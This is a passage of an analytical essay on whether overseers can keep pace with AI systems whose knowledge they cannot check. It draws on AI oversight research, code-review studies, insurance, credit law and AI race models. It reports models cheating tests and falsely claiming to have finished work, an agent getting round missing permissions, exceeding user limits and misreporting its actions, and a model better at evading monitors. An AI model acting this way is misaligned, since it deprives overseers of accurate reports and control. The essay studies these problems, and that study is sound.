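The researchers looked for concepts in the activations of AlphaZero's neural network. They defined a concept as a direction in those activations that distinguishes the line of play AlphaZero preferred from lines it considered and rejected. They kept concepts that AlphaZero's own games represented better than human games did, which suggested that people might not already know them. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it and tested whether that version played better in other such positions.

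Four top grandmasters each tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With so few players, practice or easier positions might explain some of the improvement.

The grandmasters saw moves and had to work out the ideas for themselves. They may have learned something closer to the baker's feel for dough than to a theory they could explain. That would be enough for Wei Dai's overseer, who only needs to see for herself that an action is good. But an overseer who learns a machine's intuition by imitation also learns its mistakes, unless something like the result of a chess game exposes them.

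The study measured success on selected positions, not playing strength, so it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's strength the players acquired. That share is probably very small, because no grandmaster plays near AlphaZero's level and the researchers chose concepts that a learner could pick up from examples. The players therefore learned none of AlphaZero's knowledge that is too diffuse to teach this way.

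People learn much more quickly when knowledge fits into a theory. Alex Flint, who replied to Christiano's 2020 essay, imagined the network that predicts the planets' positions but gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms. With Newton's laws, anyone can calculate the weight from the orbit of Neptune's moon Triton:

M = 4π²a³/(GT²),

where G is the gravitational constant, a is the moon's distance from the planet and T is the time it takes to go round. With a distance of 355,000 kilometres and a time of 5.88 days, M is about 10²⁶ kilograms. The theory turns a question that the network couldn't reliably answer into one that an astronomer can settle with a telescope and a line of arithmetic.

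If AI systems can produce theories like this along with their predictions, overseers will catch up quickly wherever such theories exist. Flint's example doesn't show how common such theories are. There may be no short formula, for example, behind a judgement that a piece of code will be hard to maintain.

### Using AI to supervise AI

In 2020 Christiano doubted that either amplification or debate could solve the problem on its own, because he thought AI systems would eventually have "some inaccessible knowledge that is never produced by amplification". He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy. It gives the overseer much of the AI's speed, size and experience, which removes the most obvious reasons for an overseer to fall behind.

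Christiano described the remaining obstacle as getting a model to report information it already has. A model that predicts Alice's behaviour well could learn to answer whether she is happy either by reporting what it has inferred about her or by giving whatever answer will most please its trainer, as the model that explained Bob's refusal of ice cream did.

If developers ask 1,000 questions and can check 900 of the answers, a truthful model and a pleasing model will both get those 900 right. On the other 100, the truthful model is marked wrong in, say, five cases where the truth looks wrong to the overseer, while the pleasing model is never marked wrong. Training therefore favours the pleasing model by 1,000 to 995. Christiano thought that pleasing the overseer might also be simpler to learn, because predicting the trainer's reaction is a kind of checkable task the model already does well,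 while describing Alice's thoughts requires new machinery.

Christiano suggested some ways round this. A model that aims to please its overseers has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, so it may need slightly more computation than one that just reports the truth. Developers could favour models that compute less, but they might lose performance too. They could also have each version of a model help check the next, before the new version has had much chance to change its habits. Christiano found these ideas brittle but worth pursuing.

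By December 2022 he had a more specific picture, which he explained to Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In this picture, developers train a planning AI by evaluating a random sample of its decisions with the help of a supervisor AI. The planner and the supervisor are two outputs of the same network and receive the same data. If the planner uses a calculator, for example, the supervisor also receives the result. Human evaluators, with AI assistance, reward the planner for plans with good consequences and the supervisor for accurate answers.

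Alfour asked how the supervisor could judge plans far more complex and dangerous than any it had seen in training. Christiano asked in reply what would let the planner devise such plans but keep the supervisor from evaluating them. If both depend on the same network, whatever improves one should tend to improve the other. This is a good answer to the claim that overseers must always lag behind, because a supervisor built into the machine improves along with it, while a human who reads reports from a separate machine has to catch up with each new generation.

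But sharing a network doesn't guarantee that the supervisor uses everything in it. Christiano said his research concerned cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions. In the earlier example, the network could contain the information that Alice is unhappy, and the planner could use it to plan a conversation with her while the supervisor reports whatever the evaluators find believable.

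Alfour also objected that an AI that takes notes, uses tools and works with other AI systems becomes part of a larger system, which may contain knowledge that no single network does. Similarly, a company can build an aeroplane even though none of its employees knows how to build one alone. Christiano answered that some particular AI must first decide to build or join the larger system, and that the supervisor can evaluate this decision, including its effects on later supervision. His answer works if those effects are foreseeable at the time, but they may not be if the larger system develops through thousands of small decisions that each look harmless.

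### When the gap in ability widens

Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight fails as the AI pulls ahead, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied four games in which a weaker language model tries to oversee a stronger one, and rated the players with Elo scores, as chess does. If the stronger player's rating in a game is Δ points higher, the weaker player wins with probability

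1/(1 + 10^(Δ/400)).

A gap of 400 Elo points leaves the weaker player about a 9% chance of winning. But the gap within an oversight game can be smaller or larger than the gap in general ability, depending on how much the game favours the overseer.

The researchers also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the following success rates:

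| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of bluffing | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. Adding stages doesn't necessarily help, because each smaller step is more likely to succeed but all of them must. Suppose a game gives the overseer an advantage worth 300 points. A single overseer facing a 400-point gap in general ability then succeeds 36% of the time. Splitting the gap into two stages of 200 points raises the success rate to 64% for each stage and 41% for both together. With four stages of 100 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

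These results suggest that a fixed overseer will struggle to supervise much more capable systems, and that debate is considerably more promising than the alternatives. But the stronger player in these games was trying to win, as a spy or saboteur would. An honest system that merely knows more than its overseer would be easier to supervise, so the figures don't measure how much of such a system's knowledge goes unchecked. In Kirchner's experiment, for instance, a far weaker verifier was enough to keep the helpful prover's solutions easy to check.

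### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

Overseers may also fail when the AI isn't trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. Each generation helps to estimate whether its successor is trustworthy, which should remain feasible if the gap between them stays small. The plan is a large-scale version of the hope that AI assistance will let overseers keep up with the AI they oversee.

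Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as recognising whether a photograph shows a bus. Their judgement is systematically flawed on others, such as deciding what experiments on today's models imply about a much more capable one. Training an AI to earn people's approval on such a task rewards it for research that looks right, and the mistakes that survive are those reviewers tend to miss.

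To illustrate this selection with invented numbers, suppose an AI's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 and miss 26. Training then eliminates each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, which leaves 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 9 of these and miss 17.

The reports have improved, since reviewers now miss 17 errors instead of 26. But missed errors have fallen by only 35%, while caught errors have fallen by 88%, so a developer who judged progress by caught errors would greatly overestimate it. Training may also turn obvious errors into subtle ones. If that happened to a quarter of the 72 obvious errors that disappeared, reviewers would miss about 33 errors, more than the original 26.

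AI systems can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues describe a research agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it, but others may depend on clues too faint for a reviewer to check, and some research may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

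Adding reviewers helps less if they share weaknesses. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five may miss it in 10% of cases. A related problem is that results that depend on one another fail together, as happened on a small scale with the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts.

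Bowkis and colleagues rely on argument and do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors. They cite evidence that models cut corners when tasks get hard. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Most errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

Their argument also applies less to ordinary business. They accept that in most fields people correct mistakes through repeated attempts, because later research or real use exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and new theory forced them to give it up. A wholesaler who approves a poor supplier finds out when the food arrives. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI is safe may not get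 a second attempt. Better-equipped overseers are therefore most likely to catch up where people can discover mistakes without much harm.

### How much a delay costs

Overseers who eventually catch up may still lose a lot in the meantime. How quickly they catch up depends partly on how much developers spend on oversight. In a 2022 discussion with Alfour, Christiano expected 5 to 50% of total investment in AI to go to alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5%, and doubted that extra money would buy much progress, because funders struggle to tell which alignment research is useful.

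Suppose AI systems discover techniques that raise a firm's output by a fraction g each year. A cautious firm adopts the same techniques, but only after its overseer has checked them, which takes D years. At any given time its output is below that of an unrestricted firm by

1 − (1 + g)^(−D).

| Delay before the overseer can check | Output grows 10% a year | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
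| Two weeks | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Three months | 2.4% | 16% |
| Two years | 17% | 75% |

When growth is slow, a firm with a permanent two-week delay loses very little, and it could easily lose more through poor management. So the reply to Christiano can succeed even if overseers never fully catch up. But a shorter delay doesn't always mean a smaller loss if growth speeds up in the meantime. If overseers cut their delay from two years to three months while growth rises from 10% to 100% a year, the cautious firm's loss falls only from 17% to 16%. Overseers have to speed up about as fast as AI progress does just to keep the loss constant.

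The formula also assumes that overseers can eventually check every technique. If a tenth of the growth comes from techniques that nobody ever learns to check, the cautious firm grows by 9% a year instead of 10%. After 20 years it is 17% behind, about the same as a firm with a two-year delay, and the gap keeps growing.

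## Whether buyers and firms prefer systems they cannot check

A firm that waits for its overseer's checks can be 17% behind a rival and still keep its customers, if they prefer to buy from a firm that checks. Economic pressure affects AI systems only through the choices of customers, managers, investors and insurers, each of whom sees only part of what a system does. Christiano's argument therefore also requires that these people value the extra performance of an uncheckable system more than they mind being unable to check it.

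### What a buyer notices first

Extra performance is usually easier to see than extra risk. Suppose a delivery firm tries two route planners on 100 routes each. One is opaque, saves 12 minutes per route and makes a serious mistake on 0.5% of them. The other shows its working, saves 8 minutes per route and makes no serious mistakes. After the trial, the firm knows which planner saves more time, but there is a 61% chance that it has seen no serious mistakes.

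Checking also takes staff time away from other work, and when it works, the benefit is that an accident doesn't happen. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's deliveries has little reason to spend staff time on that. Some of the losses may also fall on other people, as they did on the wholesaler's customers.

On the other hand, buyers know that they can't see everything, and a sensible buyer pays less for a product that might be bad.

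### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of caution in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after the American slang for a bad used car. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on the market gets worse and buyers lower their offers further.

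The same thing could happen with AI systems. Suppose a reliable system is worth £100,000 to a buyer and costs £70,000 to supply, while an unreliable one is worth £20,000 and costs £10,000. If a share λ of the systems on offer are reliable and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most, in thousands of pounds,

100λ + 20(1 − λ) = 20 + 80λ.

Reliable suppliers cover their costs only if λ, the share of systems that are reliable, is at least 62.5%. If half the systems are reliable, buyers offer £60,000, the reliable suppliers leave and the price falls to £20,000. But a reliable supplier who can prove its system's quality for less than £30,000 can charge £100,000 and still make a profit. That higher price gives suppliers a reason to make their systems checkable.

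This helps checkable systems only if buyers can tell that the check is good. If they can measure speed but not safety, a supplier who spends £20,000 on safety gets the same price as one who spends nothing. Akerlof's mechanism then drives out safe suppliers instead of opaque ones. Buyers of AI are often in this position. They can time a model on their own work, but they mostly depend on its developer to tell them how easy its reasoning is to monitor.

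Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help when buyers cannot check quality. A promise to pay £200,000 after a serious failure costs a supplier £2,000 on average if its system fails 1% of the time, and £20,000 if it fails 10% of the time, so suppliers of reliable systems can make the promise more cheaply. However, the guarantee is worth nothing if nobody finds out about the failure or the supplier can't pay.

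### Insurers and courts

Insurers have a stronger reason than most buyers to think about rare failures, because they pay for them. If an AI system causes a £2 million loss once in 200 years of use, a fair premium is £10,000 a year. But an insurer who can't check the system, and so can't rule out one such loss every 20 years, may charge £100,000. The owner then pays an extra £90,000 a year because the insurer is uncertain, even if the system is reliable.

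Some AI insurance policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. By mid-2026, insurers had also filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states. A strict reading of a black-box exclusion would rule out almost any large language model, so the exclusion gives a firm little reason to choose a more checkable model unless that model qualifies for cover.

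Other insurers cover the risk and try to control it. Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, which covers agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. Such cover could make firms less careful, since the insurer bears the loss. It encourages better controls only if firms that have them pay lower premiums.

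The amounts of insurance cover available are also small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI think the largest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion claim. But insurers often run simulations to measure a model's error rate before they cover it, which gives buyers something close to an independent audit.

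Courts can also make firms pay for failures. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The passenger could bring that claim because he knew what the chatbot had told him and how much money he had lost. But a customer who pays slightly too much because an AI has learned which customers don't compare prices may never find out, let alone sue.

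Even when the damage is obvious, it may be unclear who pays for it. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers an agent that attacks another business while carrying out its task. The victim's cyber insurance may well cover the damage. The operator's cyber policy won't automatically cover its liability, and its insurance for professional errors generally requires someone to allege that the operator did something wrong. An operator that can't pass on the cost has more reason to control its agents, provided the victim can show that the operator was responsible.

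### Trading on signals that nobody could explain

Quantitative trading funds, which trade using computer models, faced a similar choice decades ago. Their researchers look for signals, which are patterns in past market data that predict later prices. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a history of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, Gregory Zuckerman reports that by 1997 the firm's researchers couldn't fully explain more than half of the signals they found. Most quantitative firms ignored signals if they couldn't think of a plausible reason for them, but Renaissance used them if the statistics were strong enough. Its Medallion fund became one of the most profitable in history.

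Other firms' caution made these signals more valuable. When many traders act on a pattern, their trades move the price and the pattern disappears. Patterns that made no sense lasted longer because most rivals wouldn't trade on them. So a firm that trades on patterns it can't explain can make exceptional profits, partly because most of the industry insists on reasons.

Renaissance still rejected patterns that seemed absurd. When a signal was puzzling, the firm risked only small sums on it at first while its researchers looked for an explanation, which they often found. This approach resembles Wei Dai's proposal to rely on track records.

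Trading suits this approach because feedback is fast and each bet can be small. If a signal is right 50.75% of the time and each trade wins or loses £1, the chance of being ahead is about 52% after 100 independent trades and about 93% after 10,000. A fund that trades thousands of times a day can find out within days or weeks whether a signal works. For many years Medallion has mainly managed money for the firm's own staff, so the people who decided to trust its signals also bore most of the losses when they failed.

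But daily profits don't reveal every risk. In August 2007, many quantitative funds suffered large losses within a few days, apparently because they held similar investments and some of them began to sell. Until then, their trades had looked fairly independent. A fund couldn't tell from its own record how many others were relying on the same patterns.

In trading, as with the particle accelerator, results are easy to measure. Some firms in such settings will act on uncheckable knowledge, and they can make a great deal of money by doing so. The trading case is much weaker evidence about the owner of a computer network, who has no daily figure for how secure it is.

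### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders can also measure their results, since borrowers either repay or don't, but the law requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. These must describe the factors the lender actually used, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low.

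This rule would be expensive if opaque models predicted repayment much better. *Machine learning for credit scoring* (Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues, 2022) compares opaque and interpretable models. Lenders usually use logistic regression, which weights each factor and adds up the results. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is generally more accurate but much harder to interpret. The researchers took simple rules from small decision trees, such as whether an applicant has both a low income and large debts, and added them to a logistic regression. On four sets of real lending data, the new model was significantly more accurate than ordinary logistic regression and competitive with the random forest.

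The credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build an explainable model of credit risk. Chen, Rudin and colleagues (2018) responded with a model that groups related factors into smaller scores, then combines those scores into an estimate of overall risk. They reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data, although anyone could see how each factor affected the result.

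In both cases the explainable model was as accurate as the opaque one, or nearly so. But these data sets contain a limited number of facts about each applicant, most of which have an obvious meaning. A lender that used years of bank transactions might lose more accuracy by insisting on a readable model. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a large lender. If it makes 100,000 loans, loses £3,000 on each default, and could prevent one more default per 1,000 loans with an opaque model, using the readable model costs it £300,000.

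The law also requires less understanding than Christiano's overseer would need. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without knowing why people who have recently moved are less likely to repay. It can also use a complicated model, then calculate which factors lowered the applicant's score the most. A lender can therefore give accurate reasons for a refusal while relying on patterns as puzzling as those at Renaissance.

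### When AI writes code faster than people can review it

Software firms have recently had to decide how much unchecked work to accept. A developer usually submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of a product. AI has made pull requests much quicker to write, but people still need time to read them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra work done with AI tools reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted the tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

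Demirer and colleagues attribute this difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If A is the amount of AI-written code, H is human effort and both have equal weight (an invented assumption), then

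output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Output is 1 when AI-written code (A) and human effort (H) are both 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24, and even an unlimited amount of AI-written code couldn't raise it above 1.26. If A rises to 2.8 and H rises to 1.5, output reaches 1.80. A firm in this position gains much more from removing the human bottleneck than from producing more code. It could remove the bottleneck by hiring reviewers, but it could also let code through without them.

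*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers up to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
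| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automated system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output by about 46%. Total pull requests grew faster than pull requests per developer, reaching 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

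For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, but the number with a reviewer's comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. Each reviewer commented on roughly as many pull requests as before. When reviewers handled the extra ones, they mostly approved them without comment. The company added some human review but automated much more, and the average change received less human scrutiny. Late in the study, the company began letting an automated system approve some changes by itself.

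The company had some reason to think this was safe. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Christiano's A/B-test company also relied on measures that could miss problems.

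Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found similar pressure on reviewers at another company, a large multinational software firm, where they surveyed 2,590 developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the relevant question, 47% said they did reviews that were less thorough than they wanted more often than before AI, while 19% said they did so less often. Code authors were also more often unable to explain their own changes. One developer said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

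Automation didn't seem to relieve the pressure. Most respondents who used AI for reviewing said it made their reviews faster and better, but AI users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users, perhaps because people with the most work were the most likely to try it. Only about 9% of the developers contacted responded, so the answers may overrepresent those with strong opinions.

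Organisations differ greatly in how much review they want. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every pull request. Debian's users must trust code from very many contributors, so Debian may have more to lose from a hidden flaw.

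These studies are better evidence about the effort of checking than about uncheckable knowledge. A skilled programmer with enough time could understand most of this code, so nobody had to accept an action whose reasons were beyond human understanding. But a firm that reduces scrutiny when checking is merely slow seems unlikely to insist on checking when it is much harder. Demirer and colleagues' figures suggest that many developers have so far accepted the human bottleneck or haven't found a way to avoid it. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly avoided it.

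Part of the gap between coding and releases may also come from weak demand rather than from checking, since firms gain little from faster approval if nobody wants the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were launching more new apps, but that total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of four large app stores.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

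An AI that exceeds its instructions can delete its owner's files or spend the owner's money, so customers have a reason to avoid it. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra partly on this basis, calling it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" in *GPT-6 Astra* and telling customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

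But a customer who relied on that result could easily have become overconfident. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Few customers could have discovered the problem by trying the model on their own work.

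On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done.

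Part of the problem was that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. A more persistent agent finishes more work, but it may also try to get around a missing permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that there is always a trade-off in safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

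A day later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says that it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price per token. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes the company's claim that the new model is also more reliable at respecting users' intentions and safety limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives the results of two of OpenAI's tests:

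| Model | Failures in a computer-use safety test | Attempts to get round a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

A customer could therefore pay five times as much per token for a model that was more capable and somewhat easier to keep within limits. Suppose a task costs $10 with GPT-6 Astra and $2 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and the models fail at the same rates as in the computer-use test. If the customer cared only about failures, the extra $8 would be worth paying only if each failure cost more than about $420. In ordinary work that threshold would probably be much higher, because a stress test is designed to provoke failures that are otherwise rarer.

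The decision shows that a leading developer was willing to hold back a more capable system because it didn't stay within its authorised scope. This counts against the simplest version of the economic argument, in which the most capable system always reaches the market first. Customers never had the chance to buy GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision doesn't show that they would have refused it. OpenAI was also under public scrutiny after its agents broke into other organisations' systems, so it had reasons besides demand to be careful. It may have lost little by waiting, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and had a cheaper model ready.

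GPT-6.1 Astra's faults also differ from acting on uncheckable knowledge. An agent can stay within its instructions and report every action truthfully while acting for reasons that nobody can follow. A customer who wouldn't tolerate an agent that spends money without permission might be happy with one that recommends excellent investments for reasons the customer can't see.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of agents' work at less than a third of the cost. It was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response to the risks. The new model was also better at evading monitors in some tests, and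 OpenAI may have judged that these safeguards made up for that. But customers are also far more likely to notice when an agent ignores their instructions than when its reasoning becomes harder to monitor, so they put less pressure on a developer to fix the monitoring problem.

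## Whether rules and agreements can keep checkable systems in use

Customers rarely notice when an AI system becomes harder to monitor, so customers alone probably won't keep checkable systems on the market. In 2018, Christiano described two other ways to resist the pressure towards effective but unreliable AI. Competitors could all agree to build AI that does what people want, even if another kind would serve them better in a conflict. Or researchers could make enough technical progress that nobody has to choose between effective and reliable AI.

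He thought that the outcome depended more on how people behave, including whether they can reach agreements, than on research done in advance, but that research was much easier to influence. Increasing the amount of research by 10% would take very little, while an equally large change in people's behaviour would be an enormous project.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI without an agreement between them. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

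A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

A team can gain a lot by cutting safety when µ is small. When µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. Here we can treat s as how strictly a team limits its AI to actions that its overseers understand. A small µ then means that uncheckable knowledge is worth a lot compared with ordinary skill.

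Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

s = µ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With e at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

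| Number of teams | High payoff to risk (µ = 1) | Medium (µ = 2) | Low (µ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Every team would gain from an agreement. With two teams and µ at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each could expect 0.5. But if one team secretly lowered its safety level to 0.82 while the other kept its word, the first could expect 0.54 and the honest team only 0.34.

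The temptation to cheat is small in this example, so even weak inspection would remove it. If an inspector caught cheaters 10% of the time and excluded them from the race, cheating would be worth 0.49. The agreement would fail if the inspector had almost no chance of catching anyone.

Teams become less careful when they know how capable they are. With two teams and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. Suppose e is 1 and the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. So the leader drops to 0.3, where the second team could catch up only by giving up safety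 altogether.

Secrecy may have the opposite effect in a longer race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the first team to finish takes everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that each team chooses its safety level once. AI companies have so far sold competing products side by side, so those in second place have lost much less than in the model. The model also doesn't estimate µ, the quantity Christiano's argument is about.

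People seem to take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that a promise to be careful is hardest to keep for whoever is losing, although the players were not running AI companies.

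### When safety gets cheaper

Technical progress could make agreement unnecessary by removing the gain from skimping on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, developers stay very safe even when they are closely matched, provided the two goals hardly conflict. But when the goals conflict strongly, a subsidy that helps weaker developers catch up makes matters worse, because evenly matched rivals skimp on safety to get ahead.

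Researchers don't have to eliminate the alignment tax completely. A restricted system that is 1% worse than its rivals might stay in use without any rules, while one that is 50% worse probably wouldn't.

But making safety less expensive doesn't always make AI systems safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a tool from a research organisation that studies AI governance, includes a thought experiment in which everyone learns an inexpensive way to align many, but not all, AI systems. Developers might then take risks they had previously avoided. Suppose better checking reduces an AI's rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 1%, and its owner then trusts it with 3,000 decisions a month instead of 1,000. Harmful decisions would rise from 20 to 30 a month.

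### What an inspector would have to see

An agreement to use only checkable systems needs inspectors who can tell when someone breaks it. Inspectors can't observe the reasons behind a decision the way they can count missiles under an arms treaty. If a food wholesaler's AI recommends a supplier and gives prompt deliveries as the reason, an inspector can confirm that the deliveries were prompt but not that they were the real reason for the recommendation.

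An inspector could sometimes tell from an AI's results that it uses more information than its owner claims. In DeepMind's loan experiment, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time. If a lender says its AI uses only cash flow, an inspector should expect about 280 correct decisions in 400, and luck would rarely produce more than 300. If the AI gets 340 right, it is using something else. The inspector still doesn't know what, and she can't use this test where nobody can measure success, as with the security of a computer network.

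Rules therefore have to apply to things that are easier to observe:

| What the rule covers | What an inspector can check | Why uncheckable knowledge may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Whether rewards depend on approval or on results | The model learned it from data before anyone rewarded it |
| Readable reasoning | The model's design and its scores on monitoring tests | The written reasons leave out what decided the matter |
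| Human sign-off | Whether a person approved each action | The person approved it without understanding it |
| Results | Accidents, losses and error rates | The rule doesn't mention reasons |

A rule on training comes closest to the restriction Christiano described. An inspector would need to read the developer's code and training records to enforce it, and these are among the developer's most valuable secrets. A rule requiring human sign-off is much easier to enforce, but it may achieve little, since an official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

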